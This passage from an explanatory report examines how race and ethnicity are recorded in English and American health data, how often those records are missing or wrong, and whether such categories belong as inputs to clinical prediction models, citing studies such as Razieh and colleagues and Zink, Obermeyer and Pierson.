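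It is safer to ask both questions for a while before switching to the new one, and to record the health outcome as well. The researchers recommend this to any organisation that is changing its categories. A hospital could then measure the missing risks directly, as long as they stay the same after the switch, but it would need a lot of patients. In the survey of 955 people, 22 were "Native" on the new question and only eight of those had been "Native" on the old one, which is far too few to estimate the risk of diabetes.

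## How often is the recorded category missing or wrong?

In England, between 18% and 32% of records in the main hospital, mental health and community datasets have no usable ethnic category. When a category is recorded, its accuracy depends heavily on the group. A "White British" label nearly always matches the patient's own census answer, while "Any other Black background" matches it less than a fifth of the time. American records are also least reliable for small groups.

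Researchers can check whether records have a category, whether a person's records match each other, and whether they match a reference standard, usually the person's own answer on a census or survey. Only the last check can show how often labels are wrong, because a hospital that recorded every patient as White British would have complete and consistent data even if many of its patients belonged to other groups.

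### Missing categories in England

NHS England measured how many records in five datasets had a code for an ethnic group in 2023/24. It counted refusals, "not known" and blanks as missing.

| Dataset | NHS providers | Independent providers | Local authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | 86.1% | 51.8% | |
| Emergency | 84.3% | 51.5% | |
| Outpatient | 77.1% | 30.6% | |
| Community | 71.6% | 51.6% | 81.5% |
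| Mental health | 74.6% | 69.3% | 27.6% |

Independent providers are organisations outside the NHS, such as private hospitals, that treat NHS patients. The figures count records, not people, so someone with ten outpatient appointments counts ten times. Since 2020 completeness has fallen in the inpatient, emergency and outpatient data. It has held steady in community services and improved in mental health since 2022/23.

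General practices record ethnicity about as well as NHS hospitals do, and combining the two sources fills most of the gaps. *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records* (Pineda-Moncusí, Allery and colleagues, 2024) covers 61.8 million people in English GP data. The GP data had no ethnicity record for 16.7% of them, and linking hospital admissions cut this to 6.1%. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording in NHS primary care* (Andrews, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) covers 25.1 million patients whose practices use the same software. The GP record gave an ethnicity for 78.2% of them, and adding hospital data raised this to 92.5%.

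Ethnicity is missing much more often in older data. Mathur, Bhaskaran and colleagues (2013), in *Completeness and usability of ethnicity data*, found an ethnicity for only 27.1% of patients in a large UK database of GP records from 1990 to 2012. Recording for new patients improved after the government began paying practices for it in 2006. The payments ended in 2011/12.

### One patient, several categories

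NHS England compared the ethnicity recorded for people who appeared in more than one dataset in 2023/24. For 44% of them, every record had the same ethnicity. For 26%, no two records matched, and for 31%, some records matched and others did not.

Other researchers have found far more consistency. Andrews and colleagues compared GP and hospital records for 12.9 million patients and found the same ethnicity in 93.5% of cases. They used five broad groups, so "Indian" in one record and "Any other Asian background" in the other counted as a match. The treatment of refusals also affects the results. Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues found conflicting codes for 38.0% of people with hospital ethnicity records, but for only 19.0% once they ignored "not stated". NHS England's 44% is still hard to reconcile with these results, so it may not apply to NHS data in general.

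The studies agree more closely about which patients have conflicting records. Andrews and colleagues counted the patients whose GP record contained at least one entry from a different broad group than the latest one:

| Latest broad group in the GP record | Patients with a conflicting entry |
|---|---|
| White | 1.1% |
| Asian | 6.4% |
| Black | 14.6% |
| Other | 22.4% |
| Mixed | 32.2% |

The hospital record matched the GP record for 96.9% of patients whose GP practice recorded them as White, but for only 34.8% of those recorded as Mixed.

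### Health records against the census

The best evidence on accuracy in England comes from Razieh, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the quality of ethnicity data recorded in health-related administrative data sources*. They linked NHS records to the 2021 census answers of 51.3 million people, about 91% of England's population. They used the census as the reference standard because most census answers are self-reported.

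The researchers tested GP records, hospital records, records from a talking-therapy programme, and a national file that combines the GP and hospital data. Overall agreement ranged from 86.4% for hospital records to 92.4% for talking therapies. These averages mainly describe White British people, who make up three quarters of the population. The results by group were:

| Category in the health record | Same category on the census |
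|---|---|
| White British | At least 96% |
| Bangladeshi | At least 93% |
| Pakistani | At least 87% |
| Indian | At least 83% |
| Chinese | At least 80% |
| Black African, Black Caribbean | 70% to 86% |
| Mixed groups | At most 75% |
| Any other ethnic group | At most 25% |
| Any other Black background | At most 19% |
| Gypsy or Irish Traveller | At most 6% |

Of the people whom the NHS had recorded as "Any other Black background", at most 19% chose that category on the census. Most of the others probably chose "African" or "Caribbean", because in every source at least 88% of people recorded in the broad Black group also chose a category in that group on the census. Merging detailed categories therefore hides many errors.

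Broad ethnic groups do not help researchers study Travellers. The combined NHS file recorded fewer people as Gypsy or Irish Traveller than the census did, and at most 6% of those NHS labels were right. The file therefore correctly identified at most a few per cent of the country's Travellers, and a health study that relied on those labels would mostly be about other people.

In 2024 the ONS repeated the comparison by age, country of birth, deprivation and other characteristics. It found no clear pattern by these characteristics across the data sources, but the Mixed, Other and Traveller categories had the worst results in almost every case. Ethnic group itself therefore seems to be the best predictor of whether a recorded category is correct.

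More complete data can be less accurate. The combined file covers more people than the GP data, but it agrees with the census no better and sometimes worse, because it fills the gaps with less accurate hospital labels.

### Too many people in "other"

NHS England reports that "any other mixed background", "any other Black background" and "any other ethnic group" each make up a larger share of NHS data than of the census. In Razieh and colleagues' figures, for example, about 3% of people whose latest hospital record named a group were in "any other ethnic group". On the census, about 2% chose either that category or "Arab", which the hospital list doesn't include.

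The lack of an "Arab" option in hospital records explains only part of the low agreement for "any other ethnic group". Even if hospitals had put every Arab patient in that group, Arab patients would make up less than a third of it. Most of the others in the group chose a census category that the hospital could also have recorded.

### Records in the United States

Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, gets most of its race labels from the Social Security Administration. According to *Racial differences in setting of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator placement in older adults*, people reported their race when they applied for a Social Security number. Many applied decades ago, before today's federal categories existed.

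Researchers often use a corrected version, the RTI race code, named after the institute that developed it. An algorithm partly infers this code from a person's name and location (*Racial and Ethnic Differences in Receipt of Nonpharmacologic Care*). It is more accurate than the original for Hispanic and Asian people, but some of its labels are guesses. For example, a woman of Irish descent who took the surname Garcia when she married could be recorded as Hispanic. Zafar, Jarrín and colleagues (2023) consider the code an improvement that still has limitations. They have built an alternative from what people reported in care assessments or when enrolling in Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes (*Harmonization of Self-Reported Race/Ethnicity to Enhance Health Equity Research Using Medicare Data*).

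The health department's inspector general compared Medicare's enrolment data with the self-reported race of nursing home residents. The data were least accurate for Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, and American Indian or Alaska Native people, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Medicare Beneficiaries’ Race and Ethnicity Data Inaccurate*. The enrolment data missed people who identified with these groups and included others who did not. *Beyond Black and White* compared Medicare's labels with the self-reports of 4.2 million people who received care at home in 2015, and found that error rates for the same groups varied substantially between states. A national accuracy figure may therefore be a poor guide to one state's data.

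The US Department of Veterans Affairs used to let staff at its hospitals record a patient's race by observation. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compared those labels with veterans' own later answers and found overall agreement above 95%. Staff correctly labelled 97.6% of the veterans who called themselves White and 94.0% of those who called themselves African American, but the figure for other minority groups ranged from 26.6% to 83.0%. These group figures are percentages of the veterans who gave each answer, so they are not directly comparable with the English ones.

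*Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* describes two other comparisons. Kressin and colleagues checked two sources of veterans' data against each other:

| Group | Agreement between the two sources |
|---|---|
| African American, European American | Over 90% |
| Asian American, Hispanic American, Pacific Islander | 65% to 85% |
| Native American | 23% |

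These figures cover only the 36% of the sample whose race the researchers considered known, so even the good results leave out most of the veterans. Maizlish and Herrera compared patients' own answers in their paper charts with the electronic records of several community clinics. The answers matched the records for 87% of patients overall, ranging from 74% at the worst clinic to 95% at the best. Maizlish and Herrera attributed most of this variation to differences in the clinics' forms.

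### American Indians on death certificates

Someone else has to report a dead person's race for the death certificate. A funeral director who does not know the family may write "White" for an American Indian man with a Spanish or English surname. The calculated death rate for American Indians is then too low, because of the same mismatch between deaths and census counts that race bridging tried to correct.

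Suppose 10,000 American Indians live in a state and 100 of them die in a year. If 20 of those who die are recorded as White on their death certificates, the apparent American Indian death rate is 8 per 1,000 instead of 10. Those 20 deaths raise the rate for the state's 700,000 White residents by only about 0.03 per 1,000. *Premature mortality patterns among American Indians in North Dakota, 2010–2019 (pre-pandemic)* found a large gap between American Indian and White death rates, and notes that American Indian rates are even higher after correction for such errors.

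Cancer registries also misclassify people. According to *Assessment of Racial Misclassification Among American Indian and Alaska Native Identity*, health datasets often misclassify American Indian and Alaska Native people, which can affect funding decisions. Researchers can find many of the errors by linking a dataset to the patient files of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to members of recognised tribes. Linkage can't find errors in the records of people who have never used the service.

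*Recommendations to improve race identification in health records* describes a review by Gartner and colleagues of 97 studies that tried to deal with the misclassification of Indigenous people. Of these, 87% linked datasets and 46% restricted the analysis to certain areas, usually because records there are better. Restricting the area assumes that people do not move much. A study limited to counties near reservations would leave out a Navajo woman who had moved to Chicago, and her health may differ from that of people who stayed.

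### Why the records go wrong

Quayle, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Qualitative interviews to understand methods and systems used to collect ethnicity information*, consulted 22 people who work with English health data, including managers, software suppliers and national data staff. They left out the receptionists and nurses who routinely ask patients the question, so some of this evidence is second-hand, but it describes several ways in which errors arise:

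- **Guessing.** When a patient's answer does not match an option, staff at some general practices ask where the person was born and infer the ethnicity from that. One interviewee suspected that staff are less likely to ask patients who look White British.
- **Avoiding the question.** Interviewees confirmed that hospital staff may enter "not stated" or "unknown" instead of asking.
- **Unsuitable lists.** A practice may have no obvious code for a Roma patient, so one member of staff enters "other European" and another chooses something else.
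- **Conversion.** Early in the pandemic, national staff mapped the detailed GP codes to census categories partly by eye. One interviewee thought that this had put some people in "other" who belonged in a more specific group.
- **Badly designed targets.** A national quality score marks hospitals down for "not known", even when the patient arrived unconscious. This could encourage staff to enter "not stated" or "other".

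Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues could not find documentation for the mapping from GP codes to NHS categories. The mapping put "Asian and Chinese" under "any other ethnic group", for example, when "Chinese" or "any other Asian background" would have been closer. Codes from before 2001 were a minor problem, affecting fewer than 0.13% of people with a recorded ethnicity.

Copying a guess from one record to another can make it look reliable. Razieh and colleagues note that staff often carry a category forward from an earlier record, where it may have been an assumption. If a clerk guesses "Indian" for a Sri Lankan patient and two other departments copy it, the patient has three matching records with the wrong category.

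Patients sometimes decline to answer questions about their ethnicity. In *Exploring Ethnicity Data Use and Gaps in Health Care*, Butt and Cooper Stubbs (2025) gathered views from 37 survey respondents and two discussion groups, who attributed this to mistrust and unclear explanations of why organisations want the information. Fewer than a third of the organisations trained the people who collect it. The survey is too small to show how common these problems are.

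Refusal is probably not the main cause of missing data in hospitals. In the records that Razieh and colleagues linked, 2% to 3% of people were recorded as "not stated" in GP data, compared with 9% to 12% in hospital data. Most people appear in both, and it seems unlikely that so many would tell their GP but refuse to tell a hospital. A community health trust in London raised the completeness of its records from 78% to 93% after giving staff a script, training and feedback, according to NHS England. This suggests that many patients will answer if asked, although the trust measured only completeness, not accuracy.

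### Mistakes and changes of identity

A person's records can contain two different categories without either being a mistake. A woman with a White mother and a Black Caribbean father might choose "White and Black Caribbean" at 20 and "Caribbean" at 35, and both records would be correct when they were made. If her GP and her hospital enter different categories in the same week, a recording error is more likely.

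Razieh and colleagues cite research showing that people in the Mixed and Other groups were more likely than others to change category between the 2001 and 2011 censuses. Some of the disagreement in these groups therefore reflects people changing their answers rather than recording errors. Venkataramani and colleagues use a method that does not assume a person has one true category, so they do not have to decide which label is right.

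Razieh and colleagues compared two rules for choosing between a person's conflicting records, which were to take the latest category or the most frequent one. If real changes of identity caused most of the conflicts, the latest category should match the census best. The most frequent category matched better, which suggests recording errors instead. This is weak evidence, because the researchers excluded ties, which were far more common under the "most frequent" rule (5.6% of people in the GP data, against 0.3% under the "latest" rule). The "most frequent" rule may have done better partly because it left out more of the hardest cases.

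Researchers can rarely tell from health records whether an individual patient's category is correct, because the records do not show who chose it. Andrews and colleagues add that the original date of an entry can be lost when a patient moves to a new practice, so the category that appears to be the latest may not be the most recent answer.

### Who disappears when researchers drop incomplete records

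Many researchers simply delete patients with no recorded category. *Racial and ethnic disparities in benefits eligibility and spending among adults*, a study of 188,588 autistic Americans, found no usable race in either Medicare or Medicaid data for 8.8% of them and left these people out of its analyses by race. Such deletions would do little harm if the missing people resembled everyone else, but they usually don't. Pineda-Moncusí and colleagues compared English patients according to where their ethnicity came from:

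| | GP record | Hospital record only | Not recorded or not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 51.5 million | 6.6 million | 3.8 million |
| Median age | 42 | 36 | 35 |
| Male | 48.9% | 54.0% | 58.6% |
| Diabetes | 7.2% | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| High blood pressure | 15.3% | 12.3% | 6.7% |
| Died | 1.9% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

Staff have few chances to ask people who seldom see a doctor about their ethnicity. Many of these people are young and healthy, while others may have an undiagnosed illness. Among patients with a GP ethnicity code, 7.2% have diabetes, compared with 6.7% of all patients. A model trained only on patients with a code would learn from a population that is older, sicker and more female than the one it will serve.

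Completeness also varies by where patients are treated. Suppose a region has 1,000 outpatient records, 900 from NHS hospitals and 100 from private clinics that mainly do cataract surgery. At the national rates of completeness, deleting records without an ethnicity would leave 694 from the hospitals and 31 from the clinics. The clinics' share would fall from 10% to 4%, leaving far fewer cataract patients in the model's training data.

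Filling the gaps from hospital data keeps more people in the dataset but can introduce another bias. In the table, patients whose ethnicity came only from a hospital were almost twice as likely to have died as those with a GP code, even though they were younger. Andrews and colleagues warn that this practice can favour sicker patients, and cite research in which ethnicity records were more complete for people who died in hospital than for those who went home.

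An invented example shows how this could mislead a model. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and 100 in each are admitted to hospital during the year. General practices have recorded ethnicity for everyone in group A but for only half of group B, including 50 of the 100 who were admitted. The hospital then records the ethnicity of the other 50. The linked data therefore contain a recorded ethnicity for 550 patients in group B, including all 100 who were admitted. If the developer deletes the 450 with no recorded ethnicity, the model will estimate an 18% risk of admission for group B and a 10% risk for group A, although the true risk is 10% in both.

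## What does a race or ethnicity category stand for in a prediction?

A health model can go wrong even if every hospital records exactly the category that each patient would choose, because an accurate label may still be a poor measure of what makes people ill. A developer who adds ethnic group to a heart disease model uses it as a proxy, or stand-in, for something else, such as poverty or diet. The category's construct validity depends on how closely it matches that other thing.

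A proxy can predict well without being a cause. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) gives the example of cholera in the nineteenth century. People on low ground caught it more often, and many people blamed bad air. The physician John Snow showed that the cause was contaminated water, which people on low ground drank more of. Altitude would have helped a model predict cholera, but only until the low-lying streets got clean water.

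### Eight things the category may stand for

| What the category may stand for | A direct measure | How closely the category tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to racism | Questions about discrimination; the race that other people see | Closely for some groups: observers agreed with 94% of self-described African Americans, but with 27% to 83% of people in other minority groups |
| Income and neighbourhood | Household income; local deprivation score | Loosely: 28.5% of non-Western patients in a Dutch study were in the poorest category, against 8.0% of Dutch patients |
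| Language | Preferred language; need for an interpreter | Loosely: "Indian" covers speakers of Gujarati, Tamil and English |
| Diet | Food questionnaire | Loosely: "Asian" includes vegetarians and people who eat meat daily |
| Access to care | Insurance; travel time; missed appointments | Varies with local rules and legal status |
| Skin tone | Colour scale or light meter | Loosely: tone varies widely within a category |
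| Genetic ancestry | DNA comparison, or a test for the relevant variant | Poorly: genetic variation overlaps between groups |
| Bias in the recorded outcome | An outcome measured in the same way for everyone | Depends on who was tested or treated |

The figures for racism come from US veterans' hospitals, where staff used to record race by sight. These figures matter because a stranger who discriminates acts on the patient's appearance, which may not match the category the patient would choose.

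The Dutch figures in the study by Parsons and colleagues concern migration background, but they show the difficulty of using any group label as a proxy for poverty. Non-Western patients were more than three times as likely to be in the poorest category, but most were not in it. Because the Dutch group was much larger, about 60% of the poorest patients were Dutch. A clinic that offered help with heating bills to everyone with a non-Western background would miss most of the people who needed it.

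Bias in the recorded outcome is the hardest of the eight to notice. Asiedu and colleagues mention an American algorithm that gave sicker Black patients too low a priority for care because it relied on a faulty cost variable. Diagnoses can introduce the same bias. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 90 of the 100 in group A but only 60 in group B. A model trained on these diagnoses, with the category as an input, will estimate an average risk of 9% in group A and 6% in group B. The category then stands for the doctors' failure to test people, and using the model to decide whom to test will lead to even less testing in group B.

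A category usually stands for several of these things at once. Were and colleagues describe a model of deaths in hospital that made better predictions for Black patients once its developers added location, income, wealth, language and education. This suggests social conditions explained part of the risk that the earlier model had missed. But income and neighbourhood are unlikely to account for everything. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) cites research on American children who lived on the same block, in two-parent families with similar incomes, education and wealth. The Black children were still less likely than the White children to move up the income distribution, a gap found only among the boys.

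### The argument that race is the wrong construct

Benthall and Haynes question whether machine learning researchers should take racial categories at face value. So do Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, who draw on critical race theory, a school of thought that locates racism in laws and institutions more than in individual prejudice. Their arguments overlap and run roughly as follows:

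1. People invented racial categories and could have drawn them differently. In 1923 the US Supreme Court denied citizenship to a man from Punjab because, although "Caucasian", he was not white.
2. A label therefore records a decision that somebody made at a particular time and place. A famous analysis of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, compared its errors by race using a Florida sheriff's records. One of the journalists later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the sheriff's office had classified people.
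3. Race has several dimensions, and they can disagree for the same person. They include the group a person identifies with, the box she ticks, the race others see, the race she thinks others see, and her physical appearance. Each is linked to different outcomes.
4. The categories rank people. Segregated housing and unequal schooling create many of the differences between groups, so treating race as a personal trait, like height, hides the cause.
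5. Researchers who take the label at face value may therefore measure the wrong thing, blame race for the effects of racism, and strengthen the belief that races are natural.

The first premise is widely accepted but proves little about prediction, since income predicts health even though money is also a human invention. The third is the most serious problem for health models, because a single column cannot measure five things that do not match. The claim that using the categories strengthens belief in natural races is plausible, but both papers support it with history rather than experiments. As evidence that race is unstable, Benthall and Haynes cite research in which Americans' recorded race changed after events such as imprisonment, but they acknowledge that critics attribute these changes to measurement error.

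Benthall and Haynes argue that a system will reproduce existing inequality if it ignores race, but will reinforce racial categories if it uses them. They propose that software should instead use data on appearance, class and ancestry to look for groups of people who live or socialise apart, and that developers should correct unfairness between those groups.

Their starting point is a standard measure of segregation, the dissimilarity index:

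D = ½ × sum over all areas of | w/W − b/B |

Here w and b are the numbers of White and Black residents in an area, and W and B are the totals for the city. Suppose a city has two districts, with 80% of White residents and 20% of Black residents in the first and the rest in the second. Then D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. D would be 0 if both groups were spread across the districts in the same proportions and 1 if they shared no district. Because calculating D requires racial labels, Benthall and Haynes want to adapt it to use other personal data.

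Hanna and colleagues agree with most of the critique but not with this solution. They argue that race affects people's lives even though society invented it, that a measure based on segregated housing may not suit schools or courts, and that people will read the new groups as races anyway. The first objection is strongest for health care. Groups based on where people live might help predict asthma caused by traffic fumes, but they would not show whether a hospital treats Black and White neighbours differently.

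### How fairness researchers choose their categories

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers that discussed race and fairness. All had appeared between 2018 and 2020 at FAccT, a leading conference on the fairness of algorithms. Of these, 24 used specific racial categories, and between them they used 14 different schemes:

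| Scheme | Papers |
|---|---|
| Black and White only | 11 |
| White and non-White | 3 |
| Black and non-Black | 2 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| Skin tone, as a proxy for race | 2 |

The rows add up to more than 24 because some papers used several schemes. None of the papers used the exact categories of the US census. Only three of the 24 explained what they did with multiracial people's data. One put these people in a "mixed" group, one put them in "other", and one left them out.

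Only nine of the 24 gave a reason for their choice of scheme. Some researchers used the categories already in the data, and others needed two groups because their algorithm could not handle more. In one paper, the researchers had no data on sensitive traits, so they used the first two-valued variable in the dataset instead. This may be acceptable for testing whether an algorithm runs, but it cannot show whether the algorithm is fair to any particular group of people.

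The survey covers the early years of one conference, and one person did the coding. It also covers fairness research in general, so the proportions may differ in medicine. Still, it shows that experts on fairness could publish without saying what their categories were meant to measure.

### When the category is the right measure

Self-reported race or ethnicity is a good measure for checking whether an institution treats socially defined groups unequally, for instance whether a hospital makes Black patients wait longer for surgery. Income measures something different, and using it instead of race could hide the problem if Black patients wait longer than White patients with the same income.

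There is some evidence for using people's own answers. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison of five ways to measure race in the United States, in which a self-identified measure with five groups explained more of the inequality in income, housing and health than the others did. The 2025 National Academies committee also wants researchers to keep collecting race and ethnicity data so they can track disparities and recruit a wider range of participants, and to report how well medical technology works in each group. But it says that nobody should rely on a person's race to predict that person's health, so it accepts the category for auditing a model much more readily than as an input.

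Even for studying unequal treatment, the self-reported category is not always best, because some discrimination depends on the race that others see. Researchers also have to decide how to classify multiracial people. The committee describes a study of men with HIV in which the difference in stigma between Black and White men was statistically significant under some ways of classifying multiracial men but not others. It suggests choosing a classification that fits the mechanism being studied. A study of discrimination might separate multiracial people by background, since their experiences differ. A study of belonging might group them together, since people of many mixed backgrounds report similar threats to their sense of belonging.

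### Race and genetic ancestry

The National Academies' 2023 report on genetics is stricter. It says researchers should not use race as a proxy for genetic variation or assign people to genetic ancestry groups based on their race. It also advises against using the OMB categories for most purposes in human genomics.

The sickle cell trait spread where malaria was common, because carrying one copy of the gene variant protects against malaria. People in several racial categories carry it, including some in Greece and India, although many Americans think of sickle cell disease as a Black disease. A Black patient in the United States is more likely than a White one to be a carrier, so the category does contain some information, but a blood test can show whether a particular patient is a carrier.

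When researchers need to group people by DNA, the National Academies committee usually prefers genetic similarity to genetic ancestry, but it makes an exception for research on human evolution, where ancestry may be the subject of the study. Researchers can measure similarity by comparing two people's DNA, but they have to infer ancestry from that measurement, and they often attach labels to it that reintroduce race. The committee criticises studies that compare "African American", "East Asian" and "Finnish" groups, which mix an ethnicity, a region and a nationality.

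The committee similarly advises researchers to measure environmental factors such as pollution or diet directly where they can, and to explain why where they cannot. It would allow race as an analytical variable only in some studies of health disparities, because race may capture shared exposure to racism. Its remit excluded clinical care, so the advice does not cover how a hospital should use a prediction model. Most patients' records contain no DNA data, which makes it tempting to use race instead.

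### Skin tone and pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates blood oxygen from the light that gets through. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs some of the light, and the device can overestimate oxygen in people with dark skin. Were and colleagues say that oximeters work less well for Black patients largely because the developers relied on data from mostly White patients.

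A hospital might try to correct the readings by race. In an invented example, the device reads 3 points too high on dark skin, 1 point too high on medium skin and correctly on light skin.

| | Dark skin | Medium skin | Light skin | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Black patients | 70 | 30 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| 100 Asian patients | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0.7 points |

Two patients with dark skin, one Black and one Asian, both have a true oxygen level of 88%, and the device shows 91% for both. The hospital subtracts the average error for each patient's category and records 88.6% for the Black patient and 90.3% for the Asian patient. If the hospital gives extra oxygen below 90%, only the Black patient gets any. A correction by skin tone would give 88% for both.

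Dermatologists classify skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and a light meter can measure its colour. Hospital records seldom include either measure, so an audit by race may be the only way to discover from old records that a device has a problem. Finding the cause and fixing the problem requires data on skin tone.

Skin tone is a poor proxy for race. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that hair texture and facial features also affect who counts as Black in Latin America, so people with similar skin tones can end up in different categories.

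### Do these categories mean anything in Africa?

The American and British categories would put nearly everyone in much of Africa in the same group. Asiedu and colleagues say that about 80% of Africans are Black, but that most identify by nationality or ethnic group, and health surveys do not usually ask about race. In data from a typical Nigerian hospital, nearly every patient would be recorded as "Black", so a model could learn almost nothing from that category.

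Race matters more in South Africa, where apartheid laws classified people by race, but the categories differ from the American ones. Mickel points out that South Africans class many people of mixed African descent as "coloured", while Americans would call them Black. In Australia, "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people. A developer who matched the three countries' data on the word "Black" alone would combine groups with very different histories.

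The same category can also reflect different mechanisms in different countries. In American data, "Black" partly reflects American housing, insurance and discrimination, which do not affect a farmer in rural Kenya. Asiedu and colleagues therefore warn that a model that works equally well across races in the United States may not do so elsewhere. They suggest checking attributes such as ethnic group, language, education and whether a patient lives in a town or the countryside.

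Ethnic group is more promising than race because access to care can differ between ethnic groups, but Africa has more than 3,000 of them, and some, such as the Ewe, live in more than one country. A model should use country if its prediction depends on which health system treated the patient, and language if it depends on whether the patient understood the doctor.

### A test for choosing a measure

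Before using a category, a developer or auditor can try to complete the sentence "These patients have different results because...". They can then ask whether the category, the patient's birthplace or a direct measure best captures the mechanism they named.

| Question | Mechanism | Best measure |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a tuberculosis test? | Exposure to the bacteria, often in childhood | Birthplace, converted into the country's tuberculosis rate |
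| Is this oximeter reading too high? | Melanin absorbs light | Skin tone |
| Who carries the sickle cell trait? | A gene variant | Blood test |
| Who needs an interpreter? | Language | Preferred language |
| Do Black patients wait longer for surgery? | Unequal treatment of a social group | Self-reported category |
| Does a doctor give less pain relief to patients who look Black to him? | His perception | Race as he sees it |

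If the best measure is not in the records, a hospital can often collect it. Asking about preferred language, for example, takes no longer than asking about ethnicity. If the hospital cannot collect the measure, the category may still be the best proxy available, but the developer should say what it stands for and check that the two are related wherever the model is used.

Sometimes a race or ethnicity category stands for an unknown mixture of causes, and that mixture may be different at another hospital. The National Academies' 2023 committee tells researchers not to attribute unexplained differences between groups to race. A developer who finds such a difference should treat it as a sign that the data lack an important variable, and look for that variable.

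## Should the category be an input to the model?

Adding a race or ethnicity category to a model often makes its predictions slightly more accurate overall, and it can correct a large error for one group. It can also build the effects of past neglect into the score. A patient with the wrong label gets the wrong prediction. Practice differs between countries and diseases. In 2021 a national task force urged all American laboratories to stop using race to estimate kidney function, while general practices in England still use ethnic group to estimate the risk of heart disease.

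### Manski's argument for using every predictor

Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that leaving race out of risk predictions would harm patients of all races. Manski is an economist, and his argument treats the doctor as someone choosing under uncertainty:

1. A doctor can sort patients by the characteristics she observes, x, such as age and blood pressure. She gives everyone with the same x the treatment that is best on average at their risk, P(disease | x).
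2. If she also knows each patient's race category, z, she can split these groups and use P(disease | x and z).
3. Where the split does not change the best treatment, she treats everyone as before and nobody loses. Where it does change the best treatment for a subgroup, that subgroup does better on average.
4. Ignoring z therefore never improves average outcomes, and it worsens them whenever z would have changed a treatment.

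The argument does not depend on what race is. Manski compares race with a family history of breast cancer, which predicts the disease partly because relatives share genes and partly because they live in similar places. Doctors use family history without knowing how much genes and places each contribute. Critics of race-based predictions have asked for a plausible causal mechanism, and Manski replies that prediction needs only a statistical association. That is true as long as the association also holds where doctors use the model, but it may not, because the mixture of causes behind a race category can differ between hospitals.

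The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The doctor must know the true risks, but researchers can only estimate them, and an estimate for a small group may be less accurate than the average for everyone. The model must predict the right outcome, and the clinic must record race the same way the model's developers did. The doctor must also choose what is best for each patient. Manski accepts that evidence of doctors failing to do so could justify leaving race out, but he expects such research to be inconclusive.

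Finally, one patient's treatment must not affect other patients. Manski considers this realistic for many non-infectious diseases. It holds for statins, which are not in short supply, but not for donor kidneys, because a patient who moves up the waiting list pushes others down.

Some patients may object to doctors using their race. Manski knows of no research on how many do, and suspects that some would accept it if the health benefit were large enough. He asks opponents to explain why society should accept predictions based on other characteristics but not race, and why the social benefit of leaving race out exceeds the harm to patients. Part of the answer is probably that this harm can be small.

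### Who gets a different treatment?

In an invented example, doctors offer a drug to anyone whose risk of a heart attack in the next ten years is at least 10%. The drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, and its side effects do as much harm as 25 heart attacks per 1,000 patients treated. At a risk of 10%, it prevents 25 heart attacks per 1,000 patients, so the benefit equals the harm.

The doctors' model does not use ethnicity as an input. Among patients with the same score, groups A and B are equally large, but the true risk is a fifth higher than the score in group A and a fifth lower in group B.

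| Risk without the label | Group A, with the label | Group B, with the label | Who is treated differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8% | 3.2% | Nobody |
| 9% | 10.8% | 7.2% | Group A gets the drug |
| 11% | 13.2% | 8.8% | Group B no longer gets it |
| 20% | 24% | 16% | Nobody |

Adding the label changes every patient's predicted risk, but it changes treatment only for patients near the threshold. For every 1,000 group A patients in the second row, the drug prevents 27 heart attacks and does as much harm as 25 heart attacks, so the net benefit is equivalent to preventing two. For every 1,000 group B patients in the third row, the drug would have prevented 22 heart attacks and done as much harm as 25, so stopping it has a net benefit equivalent to preventing three.

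Both groups benefit, which is consistent with Manski's argument. But the gains are small because these patients were close to the point where the drug's benefits and harms are equal. The gains would be larger if the groups' risks differed more. If using the label made even a few patients distrust their doctors and stop taking their medicine, the harm could outweigh the gain.

### When race corrects for another unreliable input

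A race category can improve a model when other data are less reliable for some racial groups than for others. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines this problem using family history of colorectal cancer. A record of "no family history" can mean that the patient's relatives were healthy, that the patient doesn't know, or that nobody asked. The last two seem to be more common among Black Americans.

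The researchers used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in twelve southeastern states, most of them recruited at community health centres. Black participants were slightly more likely than White participants to develop colorectal cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%), but less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to answer "don't know" (7.2% against 4.4%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made almost no difference among Black participants.

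Zink and colleagues then built two models, one without race and one that included race and could weight family history differently for Black and White participants. The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The model with race was better calibrated for both groups.

The model without race flagged the half of participants it rated most at risk, and 66.1% of them were Black. Adding race raised that share to 74.4%. Assuming the test data had the same racial mix as the whole study, the model without race flagged about 48% of Black participants and 55% of White participants, although Black participants had more cancer. The model with race flagged about 54% of Black participants and 41% of White participants. In a screening programme of fixed size, adding race would therefore shift places from White to Black participants.

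The models were otherwise almost equally poor at telling who would get cancer. Researchers often measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who develops the disease than to one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Adding race raised the AUC from 0.606 to 0.613 overall, and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. A developer who looked only at the AUC could have concluded that adding race made little difference.

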